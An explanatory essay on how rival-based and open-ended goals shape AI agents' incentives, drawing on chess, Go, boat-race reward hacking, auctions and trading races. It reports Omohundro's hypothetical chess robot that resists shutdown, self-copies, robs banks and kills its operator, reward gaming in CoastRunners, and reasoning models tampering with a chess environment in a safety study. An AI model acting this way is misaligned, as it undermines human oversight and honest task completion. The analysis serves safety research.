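# Finite contests and open-ended rivalry as objectives for AI agents

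## Two features of a competitive goal: a rival and an endpoint

An AI agent is a program that makes and carries out plans to reach a goal somebody has set for it. Many such goals are competitive. Developers build agents to win at chess, and companies would like agents that bid for them, set their prices and keep them ahead of other firms. AI safety researchers ask whether a competitive goal pushes an agent to gather more money, information and influence than its developer intended. Such a goal could create this pressure because it gives the agent a rival to beat and because it may have no endpoint.

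Suppose a company gives the same agent three instructions: "win this game", "win this auction" and "stay ahead of our competitors". All three imply an opponent. A chess game ends at checkmate or a draw, and an auction ends when the auctioneer closes the bidding. Staying ahead has no endpoint, because a company that leads in March still has to lead in April. The instructions also differ in other ways. Chess has one opponent and fixed rules, whereas "our competitors" includes firms that don't exist yet, and the instruction doesn't specify what the company should be ahead in or what the agent may do to get there. If an agent plays fair at chess but behaves ruthlessly when told to stay ahead, we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference was responsible.

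### The rival

A relative objective is a goal whose achievement depends on how the agent does compared with a rival. "Finish the marathon before Anna" is relative, but "Finish the marathon in under four hours" is not, even if Anna is running too. The presence of competitors does not make an objective relative. For example, a bidder who wants a painting for less than it is worth to her competes with other bidders, but she gains nothing from their disappointment in itself.

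Most objectives fall somewhere between the extremes, and a single number can say where. Score the agent on

own score − w × rival's score,

where w, the rivalry weight, is 0 for an agent that counts purely its own result and 1 for one that counts purely the gap. Imagine a firm that can earn 10 while its rival earns 8, or start a price war after which it earns 7 and the rival 2. With w = 0 peace is better, 10 against 7. With w = 1 war is better, a gap of 5 against a gap of 2. The choice flips at w = 0.5, where both options score 6.

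Economists and biologists have used this device for some time. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2005) studies bidders who maximise a weighted difference between their own profit and their competitors'. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a version from evolutionary theory, in which J. Morgan and K. Steiglitz subtracted β times the opponent's payoff from a player's own. Their β, which they called the "degree of spite", lies between 0 and 1 and is the same parameter as w.

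### The endpoint, the horizon and the discount factor

The endpoint is the event or date after which nothing the agent does changes its score, such as the end of a chess game. A finite contest is a competition with a known endpoint, and an open-ended rivalry is one in which the agent must keep a lead with no endpoint.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has long made a similar distinction for goals of every kind. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes episodic tasks, which break naturally into episodes with a final time step, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) contrast these with continuing tasks, which go on without limit. In an episodic task, the agent's total is the sum of its rewards up to the last step. Without a last step, that sum can grow forever, so a good plan and a mediocre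 one may both add up to infinity.

An agent's goal can continue after the agent pauses, though a pause is easy to mistake for an endpoint. Developers often cut training runs short and restart them to give the program more varied experience, even when the task has no time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns against the common mistake of treating such a cut-off as the end of the task. Similarly, if an office agent shuts down at six every evening but tomorrow's results still count towards its score, its goal continues past six.

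An agent's horizon is how far into the future results count for it. A fund manager whose bonus depends only on this quarter has a horizon of three months, even though the fund continues after that. A myopic agent is one that its developers have built to count only results within a limited period.

A horizon can also fade gradually, and for that the usual tool is the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the next period gets compared with this one. The agent's total becomes

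r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward and r₁ the next period's. At δ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten periods away counts for about 35 today; at δ = 0.99 it counts for about 90. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, give two equivalent readings of the number. Either the agent puts less weight on later results, or it weighs them all equally but there is a chance of 1 − δ that the game ends in any given round. On the second reading, δ = 0.9 means a game that lasts ten rounds on average. Such a game does end, but no player ever knows that the current round is the last one, and so planning for it looks much like planning for a game without end.

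### Four kinds of goal

Crossing the two features gives four kinds of goal.

| | With an endpoint | Without an endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Own result** (w = 0) | Get through this maze | Keep the warehouse stocked |
| **Relative result** (w = 1) | Win this chess game | Stay ahead of our competitors |

Real objectives can fit more than one cell, as the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows. Its epigraph, as reported by the law firm Goodwin (2025), calls on the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal with no endpoint. Its introduction says the country should win the race "just like we won the space race", which implies an endpoint. An agent working from the plan's wording would have to guess which cell was intended. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the government for treating AI as a contest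 with "a single finish line and a single victor". In *The Tech High Ground*, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, writes that "This contest has no end date" (Sullivan, 2026). He also argues that pulling ahead of China on some relative measure would be a failure if it left Americans no more secure and with no greater opportunity. His goal stays in the right-hand column but moves at least part of the way up from the bottom row.

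Two further features are often confused with the ones in the table. One is whether the score saturates, meaning that a larger margin of victory earns no extra credit. Chess is the standard example. In McGill's *Lecture 5* (2026), from a university course, the only reward comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A player who is a queen up may want a second queen to make the win safer, but it doesn't increase the reward for winning. A contest can have an endpoint without a saturating score. For example, a trading competition that pays entrants in proportion to their lead on the last day rewards every extra dollar.

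The goal "stay ahead" can saturate too, if the company only checks each month whether it is in front. But a big lead is still useful, because a firm two years in front is less likely to fall behind next month than a firm two weeks in front. A lead in chess has this use only until the game ends, while in an open-ended rivalry there is always another month in which the firm could fall behind.

How much protection a margin gives depends on the persistence of the lead, meaning how likely an advantage gained now is to survive into later periods. A patent can protect a lead for years, while a rival can match a price cut within a day. If every lead vanished overnight, an open-ended rivalry would become a series of short contests, and the missing endpoint would hardly matter. People disagree about how long leads last in practice. The US government's *AI Action Plan* page claims that whoever has the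 largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards", which would help the leader stay ahead. Sullivan thinks Washington was wrong to assume for decades that the American lead over China was durable. Economic models of races estimate the value of a lead under either assumption.

### Why resources and influence help with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a convergent instrumental goal in 2012: something that raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Money buys what a plan needs, information helps in choosing the plan, and influence over other people helps remove obstacles. An agent also has to keep running, since it cannot carry out a plan once it has been switched off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of the proposed examples are forms of power.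 Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with many possible goals. An agent can have reason to do this without a rival or an endless future. Tarsney's agents face decision trees that all end after a finite number of steps, though other theorems tie the value of power to the length of the horizon. A rival adds a second reason to take resources. If the last batch of computer chips is worth 1 to whoever gets it, then beating the rival to it is worth 1 to an agent with w = 0 and 1 + w to a competitive agent, which also counts the rival's loss.

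Tarsney himself concludes that the idea that power is useful may predict rather little, since an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals often cannot rank its options by power. He argues that it predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that power is useful therefore does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

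This objection is fair, and it bears on how people word competitive goals. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has other values to weigh against the money. The instruction "stay ahead of our competitors" alone supplies no such values, so any restraint has to come from the model's training. Thorstad expects training to provide a good deal of it. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But one model's answer to a hypothetical question in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a budget and a market to defend.

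His point about degree is the most relevant to endpoints. Extra computing power is of no use to a chess agent once the game is over. The goal "stay ahead" has no such endpoint, so extra computing power could remain useful indefinitely. Whether agents act on this difference is an empirical question.

### Carse's finite and infinite games

James Carse's philosophy book *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986) distinguishes games that people play to win from games that they play to keep playing. A finite game needs a definitive end, agreed limits of time and place, a fixed list of players, and rules that stay the same throughout. Carse thinks no clear victor can emerge without a fixed list of players, and gives the French Revolution as an example. In an infinite game, anyone may join, and the players change the rules whenever someone is close to winning. Game theorists use "finite game" more narrowly,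 for any game that must stop after a finite number of moves.

"Stay ahead of our competitors" combines the scoring of a finite game with the missing boundaries of an infinite one. It has no end, so nobody can win it in Carse's sense. But the agent is hardly playing to keep everyone in the game, since a competitor's bankruptcy would not lower its score. Carse allows finite games inside an infinite one, and something similar happens in business, where a single auction is often one move in a rivalry that started years earlier.

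### Telling the two features apart

Such nesting makes it hard to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Brandt and colleagues suggest that a bidder might want its competitors to lose money either because it is spiteful or because it operates in a closed market, where a competitor's loss today is likely to bring it gains later. The second kind of bidder has a long horizon but no rivalry weight. In the price war, fighting costs the firm 3 now, since it earns 7 instead of 10. If weakening the rival then earns the firm 1 more in every later period, those gains are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 3 when δ is above 0.75. A patient firm with w = 0 will therefore start the same war as a spiteful firm that considers only the current period.

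To separate the two features, an experimenter has to hold the endpoint fixed and vary the rivalry, then do the reverse. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) is an early example of the first step. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks to play the video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth until one side reaches 21 points. A player that missed the ball always lost a point, but the researchers varied the reward ρ for getting the ball past the other player from −1 to +1. If each miss counts as −1 in a player's own score, ρ equals the rivalry weight w, extended below zero to cover partners who share each other's losses.

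At ρ = +1 the agents learned to serve quickly and to score. At ρ = −1 they put off serving, because play could bring them only penalties, and in some exchanges they lined up along the top edge and hit the ball straight across for a very long time. Both conditions had the same rules and the same 21-point finish, so the reward accounts for the difference. The game ended when a player reached 21 points rather than after a set time, so agents that delayed serving also delayed the end of the game.

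*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises between language models, keeping the rivalry and varying the deadline. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a large deadline effect, a change in behaviour caused by an approaching endpoint. On a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median escalation rose from 175 in open-ended scenarios to 900 under a deadline. Anthropic's Claude stayed at around 850 in both.

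## Single games with a final result: chess, Go and a boat race

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot could be dangerous, even though whatever it gathers while trying to win a game becomes useless at checkmate. AI safety researchers have debated his example ever since.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", which he defines in the abstract of *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

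The argument assumes only that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, and his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) then work through what that would mean for chess:

1. A better search algorithm improves every later game, so the robot has reason to rewrite its own software.
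2. If its owner changed its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it has reason to resist the change.
3. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has reason to stop him permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.
4. Computing power makes its play stronger, and money buys chess books and tutors. It therefore has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

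Each of these steps holds without an opponent. In Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the goal is just to "play good chess", with no opponent mentioned. A robot that solved chess problems alone would have the same four reasons. But the argument does require some chance of failure that the robot can reduce. If p is its chance of winning, extra computers can add at most 1 − p, so a robot that was certain to win would gain nothing from them. In practice, p stays a little below 1 even with a forced checkmate on the board, because somebody could still unplug the robot before the last move.

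An opponent changes the argument in two ways. First, the opponent can also buy faster computers, which pushes p back down, so the robot may never have enough computing power. This doesn't happen with a puzzle, which stays solved. Second, the robot can now raise p by making the other side play worse, for example by cutting the power to its computers. A robot working alone on chess problems would gain nothing from cutting anyone else's power.

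The most direct objection is that a chess program cannot act on any of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. A chess program's search space consists of positions and legal moves, and more computing power doesn't add robbing a bank to its options. This is right about ordinary chess engines, which have become far stronger than any human without trying to acquire money. But Omohundro's robot can reason about plugs, roboticists and banks, and act on them. The same post also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, which matters more now that developers give language models access to whole computers.

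### One game instead of many

In the 2013 version of Omohundro's example, the chess robot's score rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. In the 2008 talk, he imagines an internal register that counts the robot's wins. In both versions, the goal continues after any single game ends. Part of the pressure in the example therefore comes from the lack of an endpoint, and a small calculation gives an idea of how much.

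Suppose the robot wins 95% of its games and would win 99% with extra computers, but has to forfeit one game while it fetches them. If only one game counts, fetching them is pointless. With 24 games to play, fetching them still slightly lowers its expected wins, from 22.80 to 22.77. From 25 games onwards, fetching them raises its expected wins, so a robot with no last game always has a reason to do it.

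The endpoint also limits how large a penalty the designers need. Suppose they subtract two wins from the robot's score whenever it breaks into a computer, and they always catch it. A robot with one game to play never breaks in, because it can gain at most one win. But a robot that plays forever with a discount factor of 0.99 gains more than the penalty takes away if the break-in raises its chance of winning each game from 95% to 99%. The extra 0.04 wins per game add up to 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4 wins.

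Without any penalty, the endpoint restrains the robot much less. It makes long-term investments pointless, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid harming other people before the game ends. A robot that values only the win has no other use for its effort, so it will take a computer that raises its probability of winning, p, from 0.95 to 0.9501, provided that taking it doesn't endanger the game. If somebody tries to unplug the single-game robot at move 30, it has reason to resist, just as a robot in an open-ended rivalry does.

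The result of a chess game may also not be final at checkmate. If officials can annul it for a week after the game, a robot that scores itself on the official record has another week to hide evidence or put pressure on the arbiter. A score in a register is worse, because anyone with access, including the robot, could change it at any time. Omohundro points out that a robot built to make the number in its register as large as possible could increase it without playing chess, and he compares this to a rat pressing a lever that stimulates its pleasure centre. He proposes defining the goal by what should happen in the world. This removes the reason to fake the number, though designers still have to specify when the result is final.

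### AlphaGo and the margin of victory

Real game-playing programs have had much narrower goals than Omohundro's robot, but they are useful for studying a different feature, the saturating score. In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the player with more points wins, whether by half a point or by fifty. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Anyone has been able to download a superhuman Go program for several years now, but AlphaGo's behaviour when it was ahead still clearly illustrates the effect of a win-or-loss score.

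AlphaGo gave away points in its match against Lee Sedol. In the second game, its move 167 looked like a blatant mistake to commentators and seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, but AlphaGo won. DeepMind explained that the program maximised its probability of winning and ignored the size of the win. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

In a blog post two days after the match, Irpan (2016) thought that even this wording was misleading, because it suggests that AlphaGo considered the margin and then decided against it. The margin was never part of its objective. Points affected its choice of moves only by making a win more likely, and its estimate of the win probability already included that effect.

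The same thing happened in May 2017, when a newer version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, China, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, again explained that his team had programmed AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin. A spectator who saw only the final score might have thought the players were nearly equal.

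The value of a lead depends on how much of the game is left. A three-point lead on move 50 can easily disappear, but the same lead with a handful of moves to go may be decisive. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) compares win rate with expected score and notes that only win rate is affected by the stage of the game. It also describes positions where a player's expected score is positive but their win rate is below 50%, which can happen when the player has some chance of a very large win and a better chance of a narrow loss. A program that maximises points and one that maximises wins can therefore give different evaluations of who is ahead.

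A win-or-loss score encourages caution only in the player who is leading, so AlphaGo's play is not evidence of moderation in general. Because losing by half a point is no better than losing by fifty, a player who is behind should prefer a desperate move that works one time in twenty to a safe move that leads to a narrow defeat. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observes that strong players in many strategy games look for simple positions when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing.

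AlphaGo's one defeat by Lee is only weak evidence of gambling. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, records that Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances fell sharply a few moves later, and it then played a series of very bad moves. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* also mentions strange moves towards the end. Some of these moves may have been gambles, but at least one expert commentator attributed the bad moves to a known weakness of AlphaGo's search method, which can overlook an important line of play. The program resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

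AlphaGo had already won the match before game four, leading three games to nil. This did not affect its play, because DeepMind had trained it on the results of single games and the match score was not part of its objective. A human champion with a reputation to protect, or an agent told to stay the world's best player, would have had additional reasons to win game four.

### A Go program that also counts points

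Wu built KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself, and rewarded it for points beyond those it needs to win. He did this mainly to make it more useful to people who analyse their own games or play with a handicap, because a program that gives away points whenever it is ahead is bad for teaching.

If x is the final difference in points, KataGo maximises the expected value of

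sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards extra points, where c sets their importance, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin at which the curve is steepest. The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so the bonus can never exceed c. On a full-size board (b = 19), with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, a win by 1½ points is worth about 1.03, a win by 20 about 1.26 and a win by 100 about 1.44. The score is only partly saturating because every extra point still helps, though less than the one before.

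The choice between a big, risky win and a small, safe one shows the difference. The table gives each option's expected score under three rules, assuming that any loss is by 1½ points.

| Scoring rule | 80% chance of winning by 20 | 99% chance of winning by 1½ |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.60 | **0.98** |
| Points only | **15.7** | 1.47 |
| Wu's formula (c = 0.5, x₀ = 0) | 0.80 | **1.00** |

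Wu's formula gives the same result as AlphaGo here, but it would rank the 20-point win above the 99% option if the chance of that win rose from 80% to more than about 89%. The formula therefore trades some safety for a larger margin. In actual play, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects before each search, so small improvements on that margin still raise the score, while large, unlikely gains add little. Wu also cut c from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of the main training run.

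Under a win-or-loss score, a game is effectively over once one side is certain to win, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, resigned such games during training. KataGo plays its training games to the end. Wu notes that this still has some learning value, since the bonus makes points matter even in a position that is already won or lost.

A company that asks an agent to beat a competitor "by as much as possible" adds a similar bonus for the margin of victory, usually without Wu's upper limit.

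### A boat race with no reward for finishing

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described what happened when its researchers trained an agent on the game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, and the researchers had assumed that the points would reflect this aim well enough.

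In the boat race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

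The rules of the boat race made it a relative contest with an endpoint, since it had rivals and a finishing line, but neither was part of what the agent maximised. The agent had a rivalry weight of 0, so the other boats were only obstacles, and it had no reason to go to the finishing line.

Adding a reward for finishing might not have been enough. Suppose each circle in the lagoon earns 30 points, the agent discounts future points by a factor of 0.99 per circle, and crossing the line ends the run. Circling forever is then worth 30/(1 − 0.99) = 3,000 points, so the agent would keep circling even if finishing earned 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling is worth only 300, and the same reward would lead the agent to finish. When an agent can earn points by delaying the end, finishing means giving up those points.

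DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the final outcome alone is hard to learn from. These rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns every position a number, such as one that rises towards the finish, and bases the reward on changes in that number. A boat then gains points when it moves forward and loses them when it drifts back, so a full circle earns nothing, leaving discounting aside.

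OpenAI suggested other remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and from human feedback. It also proposed training the agent on many similar games so that it would learn the common-sense goal of finishing the race, but warned that this could fail too. An agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty might behave the same way in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

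### From the boat to language models

The boat agent had learned a single game from its score and had no information about what races are for. Language models have that information, but they can still satisfy the letter of their training and not the spirit, which is called "specification gaming". Anthropic uses the boat race to introduce its research, done in a controlled setting, on how specification gaming could in principle develop into something more worrying.

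In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed language-model agents to win at chess against a strong engine and gave them access to the computer environment running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, two early models that reason at length before they act, often tried to tamper with the game without being prompted to, instead of winning it on the board. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked that kind of training, tried to tamper only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

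These agents had a wider search space than an ordinary chess engine, and they tampered with the game even though it was a single game with a clear end. The result also fits the idea that pressure depends on the chance of failure. Against an engine that strong, p was close to zero for honest play, and telling GPT-4o and Claude this was enough to change their behavior. Still, tampering with a game is very different from resisting shutdown or robbing banks, and newer models have replaced all four.

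The experiment also does not show how much the opponent mattered. The agents may have cheated because they had a rival to beat or because they could not do the task, and the boat agent exploited its score without trying to beat any rival. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents an impossible chess puzzle with no opponent, along with the same access to the computer, and measuring how often they tamper with the puzzle.

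## Auctions that close, auctions that escalate and continuous trading

Unlike chess, auctions involve a price. How much an AI agent spends in an auction depends partly on when the bidding ends and on whether the agent's objective includes a ceiling, the most that winning is worth to it. Either limit can exist without the other.

### A sealed bid with a stopping price

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this format in 1961. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, gives the core of Vickrey's argument, which is that a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but never the price she pays.

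Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100. Her profit depends on her own bid and on the highest bid from anyone else.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 90 | She bids 100 | She bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Bidding 100 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. Bidding less can only make her miss a profitable purchase, and bidding more can only make her win an unprofitable one, so she bids 100 and stops. She doesn't need to know what the others will bid, so she has no reason to spy on them, and a loan that let her bid 1,000 would be useless. She would still gain from keeping rivals away, since that lowers the price.

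An agent whose only instruction is to win has no such stopping price. If it scores 1 for winning and 0 for losing, with no deduction for what it pays, a higher bid never lowers its score and sometimes turns a loss into a win, so it bids all the money it can get. If two such agents have 5,000 and 8,000 to spend, the second wins and pays 5,000 for a painting worth 100. Because more money improves an agent's chance of winning, both also have a reason to borrow or take more before the auction closes. The auction's firm endpoint and saturating score do not limit the spending.

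It would be easy to blame this on the rivalry, but a bidder can be fully competitive and still have a stopping price. Consider a bidder who values the painting at 100 and has a rivalry weight of w. If she loses, her bid sets the price that her rival pays, so she has a reason to bid above 100 and make his purchase more expensive. If she goes too high, though, she has to buy the painting herself at a loss. Suppose there is one rival, who bids what the painting is worth to him, and she thinks this is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 200. Her best bid is then

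(100 + 200w) / (1 + w),

which is 100 at w = 0, about 133 at w = 0.5 and 150 at w = 1. Making her objective purely relative raises her stopping price by half, whereas leaving the price out of the objective removes the stopping price altogether.

### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction Game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction with a known ceiling but no closing time. The auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder. The second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid but gets nothing. Bids rise in steps of five cents, and the auction ends when nobody wants to raise.

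Suppose Alice opens with 5 cents and Bob bids 10. Alice can quit and lose 5 cents for certain, or bid 15 cents and hope to gain 85 (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015, *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*). Bob then faces the same kind of choice, and so on. Here are some of these decisions, in cents.

| Player to move | Already bid | Result of quitting | Next bid | Result if the other player then quits |
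|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | −5 | 15 | +85 |
| Bob | 10 | −10 | 20 | +80 |
| Alice | 45 | −45 | 55 | +45 |
| Alice | 95 | −95 | 105 | −5 |
| Bob | 100 | −100 | 110 | −10 |

Once Alice bids 55 cents against Bob's 50, the auctioneer is certain to make a profit. She later bids $1.05 for the dollar because losing 5 cents is better than losing 95.

Each bid looks worthwhile because winning leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than quitting in every row. The money that Alice has already bid is gone whatever she does. Raising costs her another 10 cents and might win her a dollar, so one more raise is a good bet whenever she thinks Bob is more than 10% likely to quit. She would never add more than a dollar to her bid at once, but her total bid has no ceiling because nothing limits the number of raises.

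Neither player needs to want the other to lose, and the table sets w = 0 for both. Shubik thought the setting mattered, though. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his advice to play with a large crowd at a party, when spirits are high and people don't start calculating until after the first two bids. According to Waniek and colleagues, the dollar sells for considerably more than a dollar in most experiments.

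### O'Neill's solution

In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986), Barry O'Neill showed that bidding in a dollar auction need not escalate if both players have limited budgets and know each other's limits. He also assumed that they cannot make threats or deals, and that a player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding doesn't bid. If each has $2.50, the first player should open with 60 cents and the second should not bid.

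The number 60 comes from working backwards:

1. A bid of $2.50 ends the auction, because nobody can top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 would pay only 95 cents more to make that bid and win the dollar, so they will make it if somebody challenges them.
2. A player who reaches $1.55 first is therefore safe. A rival would have to go straight to $2.50, which would cost at least another dollar.
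3. By the same reasoning, a player who has already bid 60 cents will pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55, so whoever reaches 60 cents first is safe too.
4. An opening bid of 60 cents costs less than a dollar, so the first player makes it and keeps a profit of 40 cents.

In this solution the budget supplies the missing endpoint. The bidders never come near $2.50, but the calculation starts from the last possible bid and depends on its exact value. With budgets of $2.90 the same steps give an opening bid of 5 cents, while with $2.85 they give 95 cents. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction isn't innately a trap and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders, but this holds only if the bidders know each other's budgets to within a nickel.

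Other researchers have looked for escalation among rational bidders. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, re-examined O'Neill's version and found equilibria with escalation when players choose partly at random between raising and quitting. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Waniek and colleagues also cite Gabrielle Demange's result that the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation if the players are unsure of each other's strength.

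A more basic objection is that Shubik's auction had no common budget limit. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analysed the game without one and found a continuous range of equilibria. At one extreme, the first bidder gets the dollar for 5 cents because everyone expects a second bid to start a ruinous bidding war. At the other, the bidding war uses up the whole value of the prize. During such a war, the player who is behind raises nine times out of ten, so each raise has exactly the 10% chance of winning that it needs to break even. After the second bid, the price has about a one-in-seven chance of passing a dollar. The auctioneer's revenue still does not exceed a dollar on average in any of these equilibria.

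Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that escalation in experiments might be a coordination failure rather than irrationality. This is plausible because bidders who each expect the other to give way can jointly spend more than they would in any single equilibrium. In their model, adding a third bidder changes the game because the bidder in last place can jump to the front. Once that bidder falls too far behind, they give up, and the other two then stop as well.

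If the game has no last round, the bidding may never stop. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) argues that never bidding can't be an equilibrium, because one player could then take the dollar cheaply. *The risk of divergence* (2015) adds that rational players can bid forever. Each player can have a good reason to continue while believing that the other is about to quit, and if both keep that belief, neither ever stops. The belief becomes hard to defend after a thousand rounds, so this is a weak explanation of what happens when people play the game at parties. But it shows that a limit on the prize's value cannot end the auction by itself.

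### A spiteful bidder

Waniek and colleagues kept O'Neill's assumption that budgets are known and made one player spiteful, with a rivalry weight above zero. The other player followed O'Neill's strategy, unaware of the spite. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful player could almost always force the opponent to spend most of their budget, and still won the prize.

This can happen in the $2.50 example. Alice opens with 60 cents and expects Bob not to bid. If Bob has w = 1, not bidding would leave him 40 cents behind her, so he could bid 65 cents instead. Alice, still assuming he is an ordinary bidder, raises to $1.55, and Bob ends the auction by bidding $2.50. After winning the dollar, Bob has lost $1.50 and Alice has lost $1.55, so he finishes 5 cents ahead of her. The auctioneer collects $4.05 for the dollar.

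Rivalry brings escalation back into a game that the budgets had settled, even though the endpoint is unchanged. However, this depends on Alice not knowing about Bob's spite, since she would bid differently if she did. Waniek and colleagues also studied a "malicious" player, who wants only to maximise the opponent's loss and ignores their own costs. Such a player can make a richer opponent spend more than the malicious player's entire budget. A poorer malicious player may do more damage than a richer one, because an opponent who expects to win is easier to draw into the bidding.

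Shubik's auctioneer could try to prevent this by closing the bidding at nine o'clock. That would limit the number of rounds, but the last bid before nine would win, so the bidders would compete on speed.

### The speed race among trading algorithms

Most stock exchanges reward speed because they process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer to sell a share at £10.00, and public news raises the share's value to £10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains 5 pence at the seller's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage (latency is delay in a computer system), and traders call it sniping.

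Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how these opportunities had changed. They compared futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, which trade in Chicago, with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moves, the other soon follows, but before it does, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each opportunity stayed about the same.

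Here competition mainly reduced the time available to collect profits, whereas it usually reduces the profits themselves. Faster equipment doesn't change how far the two prices drift apart. A trader who reacted in 50 milliseconds would have been in time for more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011.

Budish later measured the race more broadly with Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill (not the O'Neill of the dollar auction). Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so researchers could not see who had lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner was most often only 5 to 10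 millionths of a second ahead. These races made up about 22% of trading volume in the index.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money a second later. One such prize would not justify building a faster network, but 537 races a day come to about £1,000 a day for each stock. Aquilina and colleagues put the total stakes in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. The prize in each race has a low ceiling, as in the dollar auction, but new races occur throughout the trading day.

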